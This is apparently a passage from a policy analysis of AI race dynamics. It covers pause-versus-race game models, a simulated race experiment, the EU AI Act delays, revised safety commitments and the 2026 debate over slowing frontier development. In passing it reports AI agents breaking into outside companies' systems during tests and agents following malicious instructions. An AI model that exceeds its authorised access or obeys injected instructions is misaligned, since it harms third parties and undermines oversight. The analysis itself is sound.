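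Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases, which are less convincing than the mathematics. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project, and the first American satellite flew four months later. The Soviet programme clearly sped up the American one, but the case supports the model only if American engineers also gave up safety to go faster, and Emery-Xu and colleagues offer no evidence of this.

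### When self-interest would favour a pause

For bitter enemies in Armstrong's model, a disaster is as bad as defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* allows a disaster to be many times worse. In its model, two states can each race towards superintelligence or pause. There is a 15 percent chance that humanity loses control of the result if a racing state wins, and no chance if a pausing state does.

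Four quantities then decide what is rational:

- C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (it doesn't matter who wins) to 1 (the loser gets nothing).
- L is a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. It is 1/2 for equals and smaller for the frontrunner.
- σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Racing against a pausing rival brings a speed advantage B = (1 − s)/σ, where s is 0.85, the chance that a racing winner keeps control.

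If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × L − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × L − 1.

With two equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. The two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, each state races whatever the other does. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

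Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This happens for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 if the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time when both pause. The frontrunner has little to gain from taking a risk because its lead is fairly safe, while the laggard is unlikely to win unless it races. An agreement between unequal powers would therefore have to offer something to the weaker one in particular.

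A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also makes a pause easier. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races has less reason to be confident of winning.

The model's results depend heavily on the 15 percent risk. The paper takes this figure from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely, and a government that trusts its own engineers might think it far too high. If racing brought the same speed advantage with a risk of only 1 percent, equal states would need a C of about 38, up from 1.6, before they agreed to pause together. A government that expects human extinction if control is lost could still accept a C that high, but one that expects a very expensive accident wouldn't.

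The pause in the model is also milder than a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still wins and gets the full benefit of a safe superintelligence, only later. It is easier to show that states would accept a slow, perfectly safe race than that they would give up superintelligence for as long as nobody knows how to make it safe.

The model also assumes that the two states don't have to check on each other. But in the middle range, where each state will pause only if the other does, a state that cheats undetected gains an advantage, and an honest state can't tell whether to keep its promise. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* acknowledges that verification matters for whether a pause is feasible, and lists other simplifications, including treating each state as a single decision-maker with no elections to win. That last simplification is serious if competition among companies inside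 one country drives much of the race.

The paper offers evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI: open letters by researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order of 2023 and the AI safety institutes that several governments founded. But the relevant C is the one that decision-makers believe. Trump has revoked Biden's order, so at least one of these signs now suggests the opposite. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither fact affects the algebra, but both are reasons to examine the choice of numbers closely.

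### What people did in a simulated race

In all these models, perfectly rational players calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put real people in a similar situation. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology against a competitor. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

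In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moved them 1.5. Unsafe also immediately earned a player 2.4 points instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 points instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end got 100 points, and players who tied split them.

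At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player in the 60 percent group who played Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30 percent risk.

In their two main predictions, registered before collecting data, the researchers expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction, and Unsafe play was almost identical in the two groups.

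The risk still affected how people played. Those in the 10 percent group played Unsafe significantly more than those in either of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, after revising their model of how people behave, because the revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk.

The prize may help explain why 60 and 90 percent had the same effect. In a nine-round race in the 90 percent group, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. The same choice gives an expected score of about 103 in the 60 percent group, so playing Unsafe once greatly increases a player's expected score in both groups.

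Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns after the results failed to support their main predictions. These analyses were exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. The clearest pattern was that people became more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position, the logistic regression coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), which means the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. For example, a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe after a Safe move would become about 65 percent after an Unsafe move.

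The size of this effect depends on the method. In the mixed-effects analysis, which was the preregistered type, the coefficient is only 0.282 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The same 50 percent chance would rise to 57 percent. This analysis accounts for differences between pairs in their general level of Unsafe play, so part of the larger figure may reflect those differences rather than a reaction to the last move.

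The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only after a round in which both players had played Safe did each step of lead reduce the odds of playing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), which would lower a 50 percent chance to about 43 percent. This result is not significant without an adjustment for what people did in the first round (p = 0.113). For someone who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients add up to a slight increase in the odds of playing Unsafe with a lead. In the simpler analyses that don't separate these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe.

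The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to play Unsafe. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect an extra 1.4 points a round by playing Unsafe, at no risk unless they caught up. In a real race, a losing laboratory can still be harmed by its own accidents.

Fernández Domingos and Han then modelled a population of players who copy whichever strategies earn the most. The four strategies were always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When successful strategies spread strongly, always playing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 percent, starting Unsafe and then copying the opponent does best at 60 percent, and starting Safe and then copying the opponent does best at 90 percent. The model matched the real players only after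 the researchers added a lot of randomness. They had also chosen the strategies after seeing the data, so the match shows that copying could produce the behaviour but isn't independent evidence that it did.

### From pairs of players to blocs

The experiment's biggest gap as evidence on whether rivalry weakens safety is that every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but kept the competition the same. Nobody developed the technology alone, or alongside another player without a prize for being first, so the results can't show how much competition increased Unsafe play. Some people would surely have chosen Unsafe without competition, since it paid better in every round.

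The participants were also individuals making quick decisions in a short game. A government decides through ministries, regulators and courts, which may slow or stop a reaction. It may also overreact, because officials can lose their jobs for falling behind but seldom lose them for allowing a test that was too short. The 65 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that a bloc would match an opponent's carelessness at the same rate.

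In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A serious AI accident could hurt everyone, including countries that had been careful. That could make governments more reckless than the participants, because others would bear part of the harm. A leader may also hurry to finish before a careless rival causes a disaster, a motive that the experiment left out. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the results for leaders and laggards are broadly similar whether the harm is shared or private, even though private harm removes this motive. That is some reason to think the experiment is of some use for understanding shared risks, but the result comes from a model, not from observed behaviour.

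Most importantly, the researchers made Unsafe the faster choice by design. Whether this holds for AI depends on the safety practice. Delaying a release by six months slows a developer by the full six months, while a filter that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks may add only a few weeks and may win customers who would otherwise stay away. Real developers can also look for ways to speed up testing, which the players could not do. The experiment is therefore most informative about precautions that unavoidably take time, such as outside evaluation or holding back a release.

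Players' reaction to their opponent's last move is the finding most likely to matter for blocs, because it resembles a security dilemma and cooperation experiments often find the same kind of copying. But the players saw exactly what their opponent had chosen, whereas governments rarely know how thoroughly a foreign laboratory tests its models. Governments react instead to speeches, leaks and product launches, so they can easily respond to carelessness that never happened.

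Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency and monitoring, so that developers don't feel pressed to match unsafe behaviour. This is compatible with Armstrong's warning about too much information, because the danger in the models comes from knowing how capable a rival is, while players in the experiment reacted to how careful the rival had been. A government could in principle publish its safety checks without disclosing its best model's performance. In practice the two are hard to separate, since publishing the results of a test for whether a model can help with a cyberattack also shows rivals how good the model is at cyberattacks.

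## The delayed EU AI Act duties and other weakened safety commitments

In the experiment, each player saw at once when the other gave up safety. Governments and companies give it up less visibly, by moving a deadline, rewriting an agency's mandate or adding a condition to a promise. The EU, the British and American governments and Anthropic have all made such changes since the start of 2025. Rivalry between blocs is only one of several possible reasons for each change.

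### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and what it kept

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed duties for high-risk systems. Some of these influence decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Others are safety parts of products such as lifts and medical devices. Developers of both kinds must check the data they train on, document how the system works and make sure that people can oversee it. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the first kind and a year later for the second.

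The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force six days before the first deadline. It amended the AI Act to delay the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that influence decisions about people and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products.

Part of the delay's effect is permanent, because the duties don't cover a system already on the market when they take effect unless its developer later changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But a company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting duties that the old timetable would have imposed from the first day.

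The Omnibus also loosened some rules outright. Companies used to have to try to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to support their staff in learning about it. AI in machinery will follow separate requirements that the Commission still has to write. But Parliament and the national governments rejected some of the Commission's proposed cuts. For example, the Commission wanted to end registration for systems that are used in high-risk areas but that their developers consider harmless, and the final law keeps a shorter form of registration for them.

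Other rules became stricter. From 2 December 2026 the EU bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such results are foreseeable and the developer hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 didn't include this ban. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts that two months later the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after sexually explicit manipulated images appeared there. The investigation concerned xAI's Grok. The scandal very likely helped produce the ban, which affects American companies, at a time when Washington was complaining about European rules.

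The Omnibus left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission of those models and assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, weapons development and loss of human control. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Omnibus also widened the office's responsibilities to include supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms.

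It is less certain whether the office can use these powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission estimated that the Omnibus would create work for another 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other posts. A government can weaken a rule by underfunding its enforcement, which attracts much less attention than postponing a deadline.

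### Why the EU moved the deadlines

The European Commission gave missing technical standards as a main reason for the delay. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to decide for itself how much human oversight is enough, and it may get this wrong. The standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025, and many national governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, problems that were unrelated to China or the United States.

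The Commission had proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the national governments instead made those the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

In July 2025, four months before the Commission proposed the delay, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused the next day. But in June Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had left open a postponement if the standards weren't ready, so the November proposal wasn't a complete reversal. In September Mario Draghi also recommended pausing the high-risk duties. Rivalry was part of his case, since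 his 2024 report had compared Europe's economy mainly with those of the United States and China.

The companies had wanted to pause the duties for general-purpose models as well, and those duties began on time. This is the most useful comparison in the whole episode. Both sets of duties faced the same rivals and much the same lobbying. The general-purpose duties had a finished code of practice that told developers how to comply, and the high-risk duties had no finished standards. If the EU had acted mainly out of fear of losing the race to build frontier models, it would have postponed the general-purpose duties first. (One complication is that most of the leading developers are American, so relief for them would have helped Europe's competitors too.)

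Reducing compliance costs was part of the official case for the changes, but the savings look small. The Commission estimated them at €297–433 million, at most about 0.2% of the €200 billion it had announced for AI investment. The estimate covers administrative work, so it may leave out sales that a company loses while lawyers check a product. The Commission did not publish a full impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical.

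The proposal presents the EU as a future "global leader in AI" and names neither the United States nor China. It is part of a wider programme to simplify EU law, and the AI Continent plan had already hinted that this would extend to AI rules. In April 2025 the EU had also delayed environmental reporting duties, giving many large companies two more years. An AI race doesn't explain that earlier delay, but a general worry about Europe's slow economy could explain both. Competition with American and Chinese firms is one source of that worry.

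American trade pressure is harder to assess because so much of it happens in private. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules or taxes burden American companies. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, the Financial Times quoted an EU official who said Brussels had discussed adjustments to the AI Act with the Trump administration. Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in EU digital rules on a visit to Brussels, but that was five days after the proposal, too late to have prompted it. The pressure may have made a delay more attractive. But American developers got no relief from the duties that concern them most, and the final law gave the AI Office more power over these developers.

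The late standards best explain which duties the EU postponed. Lobbying and concern about competitiveness probably made politicians more willing to postpone duties than to speed up the standards or publish temporary guidance. Rivalry over AI specifically seems to have mattered less.

### New mandates for two safety institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon set up one with the same name. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The timing suggests that Britain was trying to please the new administration of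 an ally rather than acting out of fear of a rival.

The change of name is weak evidence of how much testing the institute does. Kyle said its work would continue as before, and the institute had studied weapons and cyberattacks from the start. In July 2025 the institute and its partners launched a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI under human control. It later tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5.

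Rivalry was explicit in the American case. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". The centre would still test American models for dangerous abilities, with the developers' consent, but it would also examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses and resist foreign regulation of American technology. In its tests of DeepSeek's models, published that September, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American frontier models.

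In this case, rivalry led to useful safety information about a model that anyone can download. But the same agency now promotes American AI abroad, so readers have reason to check whether it looks as hard for flaws in American models. The institute had dropped other work before it was renamed. Wired reported in March 2025 that the institute had told partner scientists to remove references to AI safety and fairness from their objectives and to add economic competitiveness. Removing fairness fits the administration's domestic campaign against diversity programmes at least as well as it fits any worry about China.

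### Anthropic's conditional pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the October 2024 version, saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

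The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic now ties a pause to having a significant lead over competitors. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue with weaker protection, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

The competitor in that argument is another AI company, not a country. A Chinese company would count, but so would OpenAI or Google, which are closer to Anthropic in both market and capability. Fear of China also explains the change poorly, because it already existed when Anthropic made the promise. In July 2023, two months before the first policy, Amodei told Congress in testimony that Abiri quotes that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries with different values. Competition between companies, however, had become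 much fiercer by 2026.

Rivalry between countries may still have had an indirect influence. Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage governments to require similar precautions of everyone. When it explained the 2026 version, it said that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little progress in Washington. If describing AI as a race helped prevent a federal law, it also helped leave Anthropic with commitments that its competitors weren't required to match. The company also gave technical reasons, saying that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and that the strongest security measures would need help from governments.

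The lead condition is consistent with the formal models, in which a frontrunner has room to be careful. But in a close race, where the models predict the most danger, no company has a significant lead, so if every developer adopted the same rule, none would have to stop. Each company would also judge its own lead, and one that wants to continue could easily conclude that its lead is too small for the rule to apply. OpenAI had moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

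When Anthropic dropped the pledge, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of those reports, and published safety goals that people could judge it against. These commitments help outsiders see a danger but don't oblige anyone to stop. A company can also stop without a pledge, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with parts of their work later in 2026.

### The argument that rules lose the race

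American opponents of AI regulation openly present AI as a race. When he announced a Senate hearing in 2025, Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state laws could harm the country's competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for a federal law that would override them. The argument is older than the current AI contest. Abiri cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, in which he warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Because the same argument was used against an antitrust measure, it looks like a convenient defence against regulation in general.

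Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which first appeared in August 2025, argues that this strategic argument for giving up safety rules works only if three premises all hold, so refuting any one of them defeats it.

The first premise is that a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri disputes this with figures from Stanford University's *AI Index*. On a well-known set of mathematics problems, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 24.3 points to 1.6 during 2024, even though American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment that year, against $9.3 billion in China. Copying also keeps getting cheaper, because the cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years. Scores on an easy test bunch together near the top, so the mathematics figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Even so, given the difference in investment,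 it is hard to argue that money alone secures a lead.

The second premise is that rules slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Complaints about the AI Act partly support this, because much of the criticism was that companies couldn't find out what it required. But that also means a badly prepared rule can slow companies down, and some safety tests are meant to cause a delay.

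The third premise is that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hurried development takes away. In the near term, Abiri argues, weak rules leave a country open to cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually a hurried developer could lose control of its own system. This is the strongest part of the argument when the dangers come from domestic developers, whom a country can regulate, but it is weaker when the dangers come from abroad.

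The best reply to Abiri starts there. Suppose Europe alone forbids training a dangerous kind of model. American and Chinese companies train it anyway, and Europeans face the same cyberattacks as everyone else. Europe is no safer, and it has lost influence over the technology because it has no leading developer whose conduct it can shape. Abiri's own evidence on the first premise strengthens this reply, because if a capability spreads within months, one bloc's restraint delays it by only months.

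The objection to unilateral regulation is strong against limits on training, which companies can escape by moving. It is weaker against conditions of sale, which also apply to foreign developers, although a foreign developer may withhold its best model rather than meet them. The objection hardly applies to the high-risk duties that the EU postponed, so they are the part of the law that is easiest to defend imposing unilaterally. Better testing of hiring software, for example, makes it less likely to reject qualified applicants in Lyon, whatever China does.

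### Laws passed during the same rivalry

Rivalry does not reliably prevent regulation, even in the United States, where several states have passed frontier AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, despite the warnings about China. That September California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who report dangers. In December Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court, again in the name of American dominance. New York's governor signed a frontier law, the RAISE Act, the following week, and Illinois has since adopted one.

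These laws are milder than the bills that preceded them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and made them responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. He said he objected because it regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them. New York's governor negotiated changes that brought her state's law closer to California's. Companies had lobbied against both bills, often mentioning China, but they also had commercial reasons to object. Rivalry may have weakened these laws, but they still passed.

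China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Providers of services to the public must register their algorithms and undergo security assessments, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Abiri sees a milder version of the American pattern in how the 2023 rules developed. The final text dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that all output be accurate, and Reuters reported that the final rules were far less onerous than the draft. But the government kept its controls on political content, evidently because it thought they justified slower development. The rules are therefore better evidence that a state in a race will slow down for something it values than that it will slow down to protect against catastrophe.

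South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024 that took effect in January 2026. The country wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and the law both promotes and regulates the industry. Developers of the largest models must assess and manage risks, and companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. The law costs large companies very little, which may be part of why it passed.

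Many specialists believe competition makes AI more dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics" ranked among the five most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The survey's definition combines races between companies with races between states, and it already includes the idea that racing leads to unsafe releases. The figure therefore measures how worried the experts are and can't show which kind of race is responsible.

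The public record shows what changed, when, and which reasons people gave. It also shows that politicians and companies cite the AI race when they argue against rules. It doesn't show how strict the rules would have been without rivalry, because every government and company discussed here had rivals throughout. The effects of lobbying and rivalry are particularly hard to separate, since lobbyists choose the arguments they expect officials to accept. Records of private meetings would help, as would drafts that show which clauses were removed after them. For the AI Act, a simpler test will come in late 2027. If the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the high-risk duties again, it will have to give a reason other than unfinished standards.

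## The dispute of autumn 2026 over slowing frontier AI

Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped part of their work in the summer of 2026 without a government order. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into at least two outside companies during a cybersecurity test. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests.

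People who oppose slowing down usually argue that doing it alone is too risky, because a rival will use the time to get ahead. Events in the months after July partly tested that argument.

### The proposals to slow down

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories. The letter had 1,324 signatories when Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August.

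*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the employees asked for the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, which is less than that headline suggests. A company could agree to this without pausing training, and OpenAI agreed. In its statement of support, OpenAI places the need to slow down "at some point in the future". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduces the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

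By 12 September Amodei thought that point had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought that a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months.

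He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check training as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
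- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes certain kinds of coordination between companies difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and find ways to verify that everyone complies.

Altman endorsed the essay the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because models speed up AI research inside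 the company that built them whether or not anybody else can use them.

Amodei addressed this problem on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he asked for a law against full recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each generation and can't start the next until it can use the new model. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller, since the developer can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

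A few hours later OpenAI published its own proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the limits as safety improves. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and will publish its own progress on that measure, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Rivals would then know how capable its models are. In the formal models, openness about capability makes a very decisive race more dangerous, whereas evaluators inside a company can report on how careful it is.

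Critics suspected the large developers' motives. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that companies with armies of lawyers would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of an article hostile to the plan, reports his view. Anthropic did stand to gain, since a slowdown helps whoever is ahead when it starts. But its own delay in November was a voluntary sacrifice, made before any law applied to its competitors.

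### How fear of China shaped the argument

In his proposal in September, Amodei argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the safeguards he wanted: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. In November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first.

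On this reasoning, American developers can slow down only if Washington also slows China. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, attacked the plan as an attempt to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. One newspaper's attack isn't a government's negotiating position, but a Chinese official would also have trouble telling the plan's safety measures from its effort to keep the United States ahead, because Amodei's third step asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. The plan also offers the weaker side little, although the formal work on a moratorium suggests it should offer more.

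Mowshowitz makes a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined. Amodei also rejects a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes developers can build it safely. If these reasons would be enough on their own, China isn't the obstacle to a pause. Amodei's promise to stop if he ever concludes that AI can't be built safely suggests that these reasons account for much of his opposition.

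American officials were more dismissive. The Speaker of the House of Representatives rejected a pause in mid-September and warned of losing America's edge to China, Al Jazeera reported. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Axios reported on 14 September that he had also said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That last remark is an objection to regulation in general. Trump had opposed AI rules since before he returned to office, so he might well have refused a pause even if China had been years behind. Still, the rivalry gave him and the Speaker an argument that many Democrats also accept.

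### The dialogue and the accord

On 25 September, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In its statement the next day, Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November. When Amodei published his sequel at the end of that month, he applauded the steps to set up an incident hotline and encourage further cooperation. A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it wouldn't limit the AI systems either side builds.

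Four days after the announcement, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

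Outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November, but not because of the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI had made their promises 17 days before signing it. The accord also doesn't seem to have built much trust between the companies. OpenAI said on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, although most of those rivals had signed the accord two months earlier. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's view that shared standards are essential so that more cautious developers don't fall behind.

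The evaluators may see less than the original promise implied. Mowshowitz credits the laboratories for letting evaluators in, but says they haven't given them the full access an employee would have, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR, the non-profit that evaluates Anthropic, nevertheless reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, a finding a company might have preferred to keep private.

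### Europe's two aims

Europe had no frontier model to hold back. On 16 September, four days after Amodei's first essay, Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament in her State of the Union address that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. A year earlier she had described European AI as "essential to Europe's future independence". *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift.

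The economic case for von der Leyen's position is fairly strong. Most of the gains from a general-purpose technology come from using it, and a country can use AI without paying for the largest training runs. She said European companies could excel at AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving vehicles. But Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface warned that frontier expertise, including the expertise needed to evaluate models, builds on itself. If Lemke is right, a Europe that leaves development to others will gradually lose the ability to judge the AI it buys.

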